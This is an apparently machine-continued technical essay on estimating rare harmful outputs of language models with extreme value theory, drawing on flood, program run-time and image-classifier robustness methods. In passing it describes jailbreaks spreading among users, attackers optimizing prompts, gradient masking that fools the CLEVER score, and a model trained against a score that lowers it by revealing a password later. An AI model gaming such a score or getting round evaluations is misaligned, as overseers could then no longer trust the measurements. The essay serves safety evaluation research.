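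The survey's method is more useful than its result, because it could provide the missing comparison of the families with data of a size that already exists. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each topic. The top 1% of such a set contains 1,000 scores, enough to estimate a topic's shape with a standard error of about 0.03. The top 0.1% contains 100 scores, for a standard error of 0.10. Someone with these scores could compare the spread of the estimates across topics with the spread in simulated data, as Koutsoyiannis did. They could also split each set into tests of 1,000 queries to see how much small tests distort the shape estimates.

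Such a survey would apply only to generated queries, whereas the rainfall records came from the process that the dams must withstand.

### Floods with two causes

A river can flood every spring from melting snow and, much more rarely, from a violent storm. Rossi, Fiorentino and Versace proposed a two-component model for such mixed floods in 1984. Ordinary floods exceed a base level λ₁ times a year on average, by amounts with an exponential tail of scale θ₁. Rare floods do so λ₂ times a year, with a larger scale θ₂. If floods of both kinds occur independently, the chance that the year's largest flood stays below x is

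exp(−λ₁e^(−x/θ₁) − λ₂e^(−x/θ₂))

This is a product of two Gumbel distributions, and the rare component eventually dominates, like the minority group in a mixture of queries.

In an invented example, ordinary floods exceed the base level ten times a year, by an average of 0.3 m, and storm floods exceed it on average once every 20 years, by an average of 0.9 m. For a return period of 100 years, the flood level is 2.1 m from ordinary floods alone and 2.2 m with storms included. For 10,000 years, it is 3.5 m without storms and 5.6 m with them. A 20-year record has a 37% chance of containing no storm floods.

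This approach carries over well when a developer knows what the groups are. Hydrologists can often tell from weather records whether a flood came from snow or a storm, and a developer can label queries by topic or type of attack. Hydrologists can't produce more storms, but a developer can use a language model to generate thousands of extra queries of a rare type. The developer could then estimate how fast the group's scores decay, but not how often real users send such queries, which λ₂ represents in the model.

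The approach doesn't help with an unknown group that the test missed.

### Program run times

Software that controls a vehicle or other machine often has to finish each computation before a deadline, so engineers want to know its worst-case execution time. They can try to derive it from the code and the processor, but features of modern processors, such as multi-level caches, make run times hard to predict. They can also run the program many times, fit an extreme-value distribution to the longest run times and read off a time that the program will exceed only with a tiny probability.

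A program that always finishes has a longest possible run time, which suggests a negative shape parameter. Some researchers nevertheless recommend an exponential tail, and some argue that it is safe because it lies above any tail with a finite end. Reghenzani, Massari and Fornaciari (2018), in *The Misconception of Exponential Tail Upper-Bounding in Probabilistic Real-Time*, dispute this argument, which they trace to three papers, including one from 2017 by Abella, Padilla and colleagues.

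The disagreement turns on the order of two steps. Suppose an engineer first fits a generalized Pareto distribution, obtains a negative ξ, and then sets ξ to zero while keeping the same scale σ. The exponential tail is then higher than the fitted tail at every point. But if the engineer sets ξ to zero first and then fits the scale, the scale will be different. Reghenzani and colleagues consider fits that match the average excess over the threshold, as maximum likelihood does for an exponential tail. The exponential scale is then

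σ₀ = σ/(1 − ξ)

This is smaller than σ when ξ is negative. (Their text states the opposite, but their equation gives the smaller value.) Near the threshold, the exponential tail now lies below the true one.

In one of their examples the average excess is 100 time units and the true shape is −0.4. The two tails cross at about 179. The next table gives the quantiles on either side of the crossing:

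| Fraction of excesses above the value | True value | Exponential fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 85 | 69 |
| 1 in 10 | 211 | 230 |
| 1 in 100 | 295 | 461 |
| 1 in a million | 349 | 1,382 |

The exponential fit is too low for common values and much too high for rare ones. Reghenzani and colleagues are right that it is not an upper bound everywhere. They add that the crossing point has no upper limit and moves towards infinity as ξ approaches zero, so that an engineer who doesn't know ξ cannot tell where the safe region begins. Their own equation does not support this. Write κ for −ξ, with κ between 0 and 1. At twice the average excess, the log survival of the bounded tail is

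(1/κ) log((1 − κ)/(1 + κ)) = −2(1 + κ²/3 + κ⁴/5 + …)

The exponential tail's log survival there is exactly −2, which is higher, so the crossing point is always below twice the average excess. It approaches that limit as ξ approaches zero.

So if the excesses follow a generalized Pareto distribution with negative ξ, and the exponential fit matches their average, the fit overestimates the probability of exceeding any value that fewer than about one in seven excesses exceed. Engineers who need the run time exceeded once in a billion runs are far beyond that point. For this use, the claim that the exponential tail is safe is stronger than Reghenzani and colleagues allow, apart from random error in the estimated scale.

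### A finite limit is not enough

The remaining weakness is the assumption that the shape stays negative throughout the tail. A program can have a finite longest run time and still occasionally take a slow path. Suppose a program's extra time over its fastest run follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1 ms up to some distant limit, but one run in 10,000 takes 50 ms longer because of an unusual sequence of cache misses. An exponential fit to the ordinary runs estimates that one run in a million will exceed 13.8 ms of extra time, but the true value is about 55 ms. Statistical tests for a change in the distribution usually detect such a path only if the program takes it often enough.

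The same reasoning applies to elicitation probabilities. Since p cannot exceed 1, the straight line of an exponential tail is cautious when log survival is already bending down towards that limit, but only then. The power law in p has the same limit, and its Gumbel-tail forecast was still 340 times too low at a million queries.

Engineers have also worked on the conditions under which extreme value theory applies. *Upper-bounding Program Execution Time with Extreme Value Theory* (Cazorla, Vardanega and colleagues, 2013) discusses what the theory requires of the measurements and when the resulting bounds are safe. One common requirement is that run times behave like independent draws from a single distribution. To meet this requirement, some research groups have randomized parts of the computer system.

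Schwarzer and Niekum apply a similar idea to language models by training a model to fail in a way that the Gumbel-tail method can predict. Developers who can change the system don't have to accept its existing tail, whereas hydrologists cannot change the rain. But engineers can keep the randomized hardware in the finished product, while a developer cannot control which queries users send.

Choosing the threshold is still a problem for run times too. Toba, Yano and Azumi (2025), in *Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation*, say that having to decide where the tail begins creates model uncertainty. They instead use probability inequalities, which avoid that decision but can give very high bounds when the tail is heavy.

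### The CLEVER score for image classifiers

An image classifier can give the wrong answer after a change to the image that is too small for a person to notice. Researchers want to know the smallest change that would fool it. A successful attack gives only an upper limit on that size, because a better attack might need a smaller change. A safety guarantee needs a lower limit, a size below which no change can alter the classifier's answer.

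Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a score called CLEVER to estimate this lower limit. Let g be the classifier's margin, the difference between its output for the predicted class and its output for some other class. The answer changes from the first class to the second when g falls to zero. If g can fall by at most L for each unit of change in the image, no change smaller than

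g(x₀)/L

can produce the second answer, where x₀ is the original image. The difficulty is finding L, which is the largest gradient of g anywhere near x₀.

To estimate L for each image, Weng and colleagues drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points within a fixed distance of the image and kept the largest gradient in each batch. They fitted a reversed Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima and took its upper end as their estimate. The family was a reasonable choice because the gradients of the functions they considered have a finite maximum. An estimate of L that is too low makes the classifier look more robust than it is, just as a low forecast makes a language model look safer.

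A goodness-of-fit test failed to reject the reversed Weibull distribution for nearly all of the images. Weng and colleagues took this as confirmation. But they also compared the scores with the changes that a strong attack actually found, and some scores were higher. The table gives the percentage of images for which this happened on three large classifiers, when the attack aimed for different wrong answers and they measured changes by ordinary Euclidean distance:

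| Classifier | Least likely class | Random class | Runner-up class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Inception-v3 | 25% | 23% | 15% |

For these images, the score cannot be a true lower limit. The formula g(x₀)/L is correct when L is correct, so the estimate of L must have been too low. Weng and colleagues note that the scores for Inception-v3 exceeded the attack distances by only fairly small amounts. Still, the fitted distribution passed its test on almost every image but gave the wrong endpoint on up to a quarter of them.

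### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that the error can be much larger. Suppose small input changes can easily fool a classifier, and we round each input value to one of 255 levels before classification. The output now changes only when an input value crosses from one level to the next, and the gradient is zero everywhere else. Random points almost never fall exactly on a crossing, so all the sampled gradients are zero and CLEVER rates the classifier as highly robust, even though it is about as easy to fool as before.

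CLEVER requires a function without sudden jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump in the staircase with a steep but continuous ramp. As the ramps get narrower, their gradient rises and the chance that a random point lands on one falls towards zero. The function now meets the requirement, but sampling still misses the steep parts. Goodfellow writes that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." He adds that computer rounding errors can accidentally have a similar effect, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

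Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that the score is a tool for a classifier's designers, who know about the rounding step and can compute gradients as if it left the image unchanged. They tried this on a 121-layer classifier with two such steps, one that reduced the number of color levels and one that compressed the image. The average score for a random wrong answer was 0.36 without either step, 0.26 with fewer color levels and 0.28 with compression, so neither step made the classifier look more robust.

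The reply deals with the staircase but not with the general problem, which is that a user may not know what is hiding the gradients. Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER may give reasonable estimates when the user knows the cause and can remove it. CLEVER nevertheless stayed in use as a reference method, and the 2026 review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* covers it as a way to estimate L.

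### Random inputs and deliberate search

Sampling can miss a steep region even without a staircase, because images have so many dimensions. A small black-and-white image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and in that many dimensions almost all random directions are nearly at right angles to any given direction. If the steep region covered only the directions within 78 degrees of a particular one, there would be more than a 99% chance that all 512,000 of CLEVER's random points missed it. For the larger images in the ImageNet collection, with 150,528 values each, the same is true of a region that extends to 89 degrees. An attacker who follows the gradient can find such a region quickly.

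For language models, the objection matters most when someone searches for dangerous queries. CLEVER is meant to estimate a maximum over all possible inputs near an image, while the Gumbel-tail method is meant to forecast only the highest value among n random queries. If a dangerous type of query makes up one in 10¹² of the distribution, a billion random queries have only a 0.1% chance of including it, so leaving it out barely affects the forecast. An attacker who optimizes a prompt against the model might still find it on the first day, and a forecast from random queries does not cover that attacker, whichever family the forecaster fits.

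The reply to Goodfellow also has a rough counterpart for language models. Safety training can make harmful answers so rare that ordinary sampling finds none, much as rounding hides the gradients. But a developer knows about the safety training and has versions of the model without it. Angell and colleagues' importance sampling relies on such a version to estimate the risk of the actual system, whereas CLEVER's modified gradients describe the classifier as if the rounding step did nothing. Importance sampling only improves the measurement of p for a query already in the test, however, and cannot reveal queries that the test left out.

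### How the conditions compare

| Condition | Rainfall maxima | Program run times | CLEVER gradients | Language model queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the draws independent? | Roughly, from year to year | Only with suitable inputs and hardware | Yes, by design | Yes in a random test; less so among users who copy each other |
| Is the process fixed? | Only approximately, since climate varies | Yes, for a fixed program, machine and mix of inputs | Yes, for a fixed classifier and image | The model can stay fixed, but the queries change |
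| Is the variable bounded? | No known limit that helps the forecast | Yes, at an unknown value | Yes, at an unknown value | p is at most 1; ψ has no upper limit |
| How many factors of ten does the forecast cover? | 2, from 100 years to 10,000 | 6, from 1,000 runs to one in a billion | No finite number, because the target is the endpoint | 3 from 1,000 queries to a million, 6 to a billion |
| Can money buy more data? | Hardly; records grow by one year each year | Yes | Yes | Yes for generated queries, no for future ones |

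The run-time figure assumes a particular target, and a stricter target would require extrapolating further. A forecast for a billion language model queries would extrapolate across three times as many orders of magnitude as a typical dam forecast from a 100-year record. Hydrologists have found the choice of extreme-value family critical even over the dam forecast's shorter range.

A developer can draw more queries from the same distribution, which is the clearest advantage over rainfall. For the power law in p, a test 100 times as large cut the error at a million queries from a factor of 340 to a factor of 10. Koutsoyiannis, by contrast, could reach 18,065 annual maxima only by combining rainfall stations and assuming that they differed in scale but not in shape. Neighboring stations can also record the same storm, so the pooled sample contains less information than its size suggests.

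The advantage disappears if the generated queries differ from the ones users send. Extreme value theory extrapolates within one distribution, and Engelke and colleagues treat a change in distribution as a separate problem. Sampling more queries from a generator improves the forecast for that generator but may not reduce the error for real traffic.

Change over time can also affect the shape of the tail. Koutsoyiannis notes that if the parameters of daily rainfall vary slightly, the limit may become Fréchet instead of Gumbel. The gamma mixture of topics works the same way if the rate varies by month instead of by topic. A developer who pools a year of user queries could therefore find a heavier tail than in any single month. Queries can also change faster than climate, which usually changes over decades, because a new jailbreak can spread among users within days.

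Copying also weakens the assumption of independence. Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis cite a 1974 result that the three limiting families still apply to dependent data, as long as high values far apart in the sequence are not linked. Annual rainfall maxima may come close to meeting this condition, but a jailbreak that users share for months links high scores across millions of queries.

Developers can check their forecasts far sooner than hydrologists can check a 10,000-year rainfall estimate, because a model that handles billions of queries a day receives a million within minutes. The developer could score a random million queries and compare the highest elicitation probability with the forecast. Repeating this every month would show whether the forecasts tend to be too low for real traffic, but only after the model has answered those queries.

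## What should be fitted or reported instead?

A developer who must decide before release cannot test the forecast on real traffic first. Several changes to the method make it depend less on a single straight-line fit, but each needs more queries or adds an assumption.

### Letting the data choose the shape

The most direct change is to fit a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ left free, then put the estimates of ξ and σ into the quantile formula, as Engelke and colleagues describe. The developer should also report an interval. A profile-likelihood interval suits this problem because it can be asymmetric. For each candidate value of Q(n), the developer finds the best-fitting ξ and σ among those that produce that value. The 95% interval contains every candidate whose best fit has a log-likelihood within 1.92 of the overall maximum.

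The Fréchet tail in ψ with ξ = 0.3 and σ = 0.3 shows what this costs. One percent of queries lie above its threshold of −3, so a test of 1,000 queries supplies about ten excesses and a test of 10,000 about 100. To leave luck out of it, place the excesses at evenly spaced quantiles of the true tail (with ten, the values that 5%, 15%, and so on up to 95% of excesses exceed), and treat the 1% as known. For 100,000 deployed queries, the true Q_p(n) is 0.98:

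| Shape | Excesses, k | Best estimate of Q_p(100,000) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at zero | 10 | 0.25 | 0.013 to 0.91 |
| Fixed at zero | 100 | 0.33 | 0.16 to 0.56 |
| Free | 10 | 0.63 | 0.006 to 1 |
| Free | 100 | 0.97 | 0.4 to 1 |

Both intervals contain the true value when the shape is free, but neither does when the shape is fixed at zero. The free-shape interval from ten excesses is so wide that it rules out almost nothing. Its lower limit is even below 0.009, the highest probability in the test, because the fit accounts for the possibility that the top score was unusually high by chance. In terms of the score, the free-shape interval runs from −1.6 to several thousand with ten excesses, and from 0.2 to 22 with 100.

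The best estimate of the shape parameter ξ is 0.13 with ten excesses and 0.28 with 100. Estimating ξ instead of fixing it therefore corrects only part of the error with ten excesses, even in a perfectly typical sample. For a developer with 1,000 queries, estimating ξ gives an interval that reflects the uncertainty but is of little use as a forecast.

A developer who keeps the straight line can at least remove its upward bias. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that reading the line at a slightly nearer point removes all of the bias when the tail is straight. For a test of 44 queries and a deployment of 891, the developer would read the line as if the deployment were about 2.1 times smaller. This lowers the mean squared error from 10.4 to 7.3, in units of the squared local scale, and 1.6 of the 7.3 comes from the randomness of the deployment's own top score. The correction takes almost no computation,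 but it also removes a bias that would partly offset the line's underestimate when the tail is heavy.

### Borrowing a shape from elsewhere

If ten scores cannot determine ξ, a prior distribution can restrict it to plausible values. Martins and Stedinger (2000) did this for floods. Their prior confined ξ to between −0.5 and 0.5 because hydrologists had found values outside this range unrealistic. In the sign convention used here, the prior has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of about 0.12.

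In a small test, such a prior would in effect determine which family is fitted. At ξ = 0.3, an estimate from ten excesses has a standard error of 0.41, so it would get only about 8% of the weight when combined with the flood prior. An estimate from 100 excesses would get about 47%.

It would also leave a wide range of forecasts. Shapes within two standard deviations of the prior mean run from −0.14 to 0.34. If the tail passes through both test quantiles of the fit by hand and keeps a constant shape, the worst-query risk for a million queries is 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ with the lowest of these shapes and 0.91 with the highest.

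The larger difficulty is finding a prior for language models. Hydrologists have thousands of long records of the same physical quantity, but no comparable collection of shape estimates for elicitation scores appears to exist. Jones and colleagues published forecast errors for their 19 topics, not fitted shapes, and Zhou's estimates describe the toxicity of answers rather than elicitation scores. Such a collection would also go out of date as developers change their models.

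Sharing a shape parameter among topics within one evaluation requires less. *XT-REM* (Dedeić, Ivetić and colleagues, 2026) combines clinical studies of side effects from cancer immunotherapy and fits a generalized Pareto tail to the studies with unusually high rates. It assumes the same tail parameters for all of those studies because so few exceed the threshold. A developer could similarly share the shape ξ across topics while giving each topic its own scale σ. This reduces noise but, like pooling the scores, can hide a heavy-tailed topic.

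### Sampling rare groups on purpose

If a developer knows that a dangerous group of queries exists, stratified sampling can ensure that the test includes it. Estimating the shape parameter freely or putting a prior on it doesn't help when the test contains no queries from the group. Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to the group, and the developer draws 100 of 1,000 test queries from it and 900 from everything else. Each test query from the group then represents one millionth of the traffic.

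If all 100 exceed τ = 0.5, the group adds 10⁻⁴ to the estimated behavior frequency, which is correct. A random test of the same size would miss the group 90% of the time. If none of the 100 exceeds τ, the group's contribution is at most about 3 × 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence. The bound for the remaining traffic rises slightly, from 0.0030 to 0.0033, because fewer queries test it.

To forecast beyond the test, the developer should fit each group separately and add the results, weighting each by its share of traffic w_g:

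S(x) = Σ w_g S_g(x)

However, dividing the test into many groups creates a new error: noise alone can make a straight tail look heavy. With ten scores per group, each fitted scale is off by about 45%, and the group whose scale is most overestimated dominates the sum at high scores.

The groups should cover style as well as topic, because Angell and colleagues found that rewording has an effect. Choosing prompts deliberately can also save many queries. Covering all 2,835 combinations in the system prompts of Jones and colleagues would take one prompt each, while random sampling would need about 31,000 prompts for a 95% chance of doing so.

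If a group's true share is ten times the assumed one, its contribution to the forecast frequency is ten times too low, no matter how many of its queries the developer tests.

### Predicting data already in hand

A backtest checks whether the method would have predicted scores the developer already has. The developer scores a large sample, fits the tail to small subsamples of increasing size, and uses each fit to forecast the highest scores in the full sample. If the tail bends, the forecasts err in the same direction, and the errors grow with n/m, the ratio of the full sample's size to the subsample's.

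The next table shows the pattern for a full sample of 100,000 queries, without sampling noise. Each line passes through the true quantiles at m/10 and m:

| Queries in the fit, m | n/m | Power law in p | Normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 125 times too low | 25 times too high |
| 1,000 | 100 | 24 times too low | 3 times too high |
| 10,000 | 10 | 4.6 times too low | 1.3 times too high |

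Two other things can produce this pattern. First, the ten-point fit gives forecasts that are too high even on a straight tail, and the error grows for longer forecasts. The developer should therefore simulate exponential scores with the same m, n and k, and look for errors larger than those in the simulation. Second, all the forecasts are compared with the same target, the highest of the 100,000 scores. If that score happens to be unusually low, every forecast will look too high. Lower-ranked scores provide more targets. As Schwarzer and Niekum note, the j-th highest of N held-out scores tests the forecast for a deployment of N/j, so the tenth highest of 100,000 tests the forecast for 10,000.

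A forecast that is accurate when the number of queries grows 100-fold may still fail when it grows 100,000-fold. Suppose a test has 1,000 queries, a backtest has 100,000 and a deployment has 100 million. A group that makes up one query in a million has a 90% chance of being absent from the backtest, but the deployment will contain about 100 queries from that group.

A slight bend can also go unnoticed. If the bend is steady, the error in the score grows with the square of the distance in powers of ten, so it is 6.25 times as large at five powers of ten as at two. On the hand-fitted line, an error of 0.1 in the score at 100,000 queries, two powers of ten out, changes p by a factor of about two, a change that the noise in a ten-point fit would hide. At 100 million queries, five powers of ten out, the same bend would make the forecast of 0.038 either about 5 times too low or about 17 times too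 high.

Backtesting on real traffic would cover the right distribution, but it has the same limit. Eshra and colleagues point out that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often behaviors occur under deployment-like prompts, loses resolution as the behaviors become rarer. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast during deployment to judge how much longer it can go on with low risk. In a staged release, each forecast could use the latest data and cover only the next tenfold increase in queries.

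### Correcting the forecast or the model

Consistent errors in a backtest can sometimes be corrected. Schwarzer and Niekum tried a correction they call post-hoc calibration, which learns a linear adjustment from forecasts on some sets of tasks and applies it to new ones. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 6 in the grid experiment and by less in the password experiment. A linear adjustment can remove an average error, but it can't identify which new test has missed a dangerous group.

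They had more success changing the model. Their training procedure repeatedly splits a large set of queries into a small test set and a large deployment set, and penalizes the model for the forecast's error. This cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 on passwords not seen in training. A version designed to change the model as little as possible cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts from real users, where the original forecasts had been too low.

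This approach needs deployment-sized sets of scored queries for training, so it is useful mainly when a developer must make many later forecasts from small tests. Schwarzer and Niekum acknowledge that it also creates a new risk. A model trained against a score may lower the score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its answer. They checked for this by sampling longer answers from their 4-billion-parameter models. The original model revealed the password in 388 of 8,064 answers and the trained model in none. They trained no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

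### Checking calibration in the tail

A backtest usually compares one forecast with one outcome. A fitted tail also assigns a probability to every high score, and the developer can check those probabilities against held-out queries.

*Proper scoring rules*, the usual tools for grading probability forecasts, give the best expected score to the true distribution, but they are a poor guide to tails. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that no proper scoring rule can reliably separate the true distribution from a forecast with the wrong tail. A forecast can match the truth up to a very high value and go wrong only beyond it, which makes almost no difference to the expected score. The paper also shows that using a whole class of scoring rules together does not solve the problem.

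They propose checking two conditions above a high threshold t. The *occurrence* condition requires the number of values above t to match the number forecast. The *severity* condition concerns how far those values exceed t. For each excess y, the developer computes the probability that the forecast gave to a smaller one:

Z = 1 − S_F(t + y)/S_F(t)

Here S_F is the forecast's survival function. If the forecast is right, the values of Z are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Many values near 1 mean that the excesses are larger than forecast.

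One of their examples shows why occurrence alone is not enough. Outcomes are exponential, with rates drawn from a gamma distribution. The forecaster uses rates drawn independently from the same distribution, which is like assigning each topic's slope to another topic in the gamma mixture. The forecast share above any threshold is correct on average. But the highest outcomes come from the lowest rates, for which the forecaster usually expects much smaller excesses, so the values of Z concentrate at 1.

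For a single fixed forecast, Allen and colleagues prove that the occurrence condition is sufficient, as long as the ratio of actual to forecast exceedances tends to 1 as t rises. The next table applies it to the line from the fit by hand when the true tail is the power law in p, using 100,000 held-out queries:

| Threshold, p | Queries forecast above it | Queries expected in truth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
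| 10⁻⁵ | 23 | 32 | 1.4 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.9 | 10 | 2.6 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.4 | 3.2 | 8 |

The rising ratio shows that the tail is heavy. If the forecast were right, there would be a less than 1% chance of seeing ten or more queries above 10⁻⁴. At higher thresholds, the counts soon become too small to judge. Tail calibration is defined in the limit as the threshold t approaches the upper end, but an actual check can go no further than the highest held-out score.

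### Extrapolating from a less safe model

In a 2026 forum post, Pernice and Aranguri estimate rare failures with a different method, Logit Path Extrapolation. It uses the model Qwen 3 4B and a copy altered to remove its tendency to refuse. At each token, it blends the two models' logits with a weight α that runs from 0 for the altered copy to 1 for the original. Compliance with a harmful request is common near α = 0 and becomes rarer as α rises.

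The procedure starts at α = 0.95 and moves down in steps of 0.05, sampling ten answers at each step, until at least half comply. It then moves back up, sampling 13 to 100 answers per step, and stops when none comply. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the compliance rate gives the estimate at α = 1, which is the original model. For example, if the rate were 0.3 at α = 0.6 and 0.03 at α = 0.7, the estimate would be 3 × 10⁻⁵.

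Pernice and Aranguri tested this on requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful prompts, that drew no compliant answers in 100 samples. The task was to separate requests that drew at least one compliant answer in 100,000 from those that drew none. The method ranked the requests better than importance sampling did, and as well as ordinary sampling that used up to 30 times as many answers. But a good ranking does not show that the estimated probabilities are accurate, because estimates that were all ten times too low would rank the requests equally well.

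The method needs access to the logits and to a second model in which the behavior is common. It also relies on a straight line in α instead of one in ψ, and Pernice and Aranguri describe the line in α as an empirical pattern that may fail in other settings.

For a single query, the method measures p, so the developer still has to estimate the tail of p across queries. The post suggests applying the method to any test with a pass or fail result, including a whole evaluation pipeline. If each trial drew a random query and sampled one answer, the result would estimate the average elicitation probability p̄, which gives the aggregate risk without any extreme-value family. A rare group of queries could still make this estimate too low. Suppose that removing the safeguards makes ordinary queries fail often, while the original model fails only on a jailbreak that makes up one query in 10,000. The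 fitted line would track the falling failure rate on ordinary queries towards zero and miss the jailbreak.

### What a forecast should state

None of these remedies lets a developer report a single number with confidence from 1,000 queries. A useful report would therefore show how much of the forecast comes from the data and how much from the choice of family. For the fit by hand, it could read as follows:

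| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Test | 1,000 random queries from one generator; p computed exactly for one fixed sentence |
| Forecast | 1,000,000 queries from the same generator |
| Fitted family | Exponential tail in ψ (ξ = 0), k = 10, threshold at p = 10⁻⁸, which 1% of queries exceed |
| Worst-query risk | 0.0029; 95% interval 7 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.16 if the family is right |
| Same risk under other families | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ (p capped at 0.001), 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ (normal scores), 0.50 (straight line in log odds), 0.78 (Fréchet, ξ = 0.3) |
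| Fraction of queries above τ = 0.5 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the fitted family |
| Bound on that fraction without a tail assumption | 0.003 at 95% confidence, or up to 3,000 queries in a million |
| Longest possible backtest | A factor of 10, from 100 queries to 1,000; the forecast covers a factor of 1,000 |
| Not covered | Other wordings of the answer, attackers who adapt to the model, and changes in the queries |
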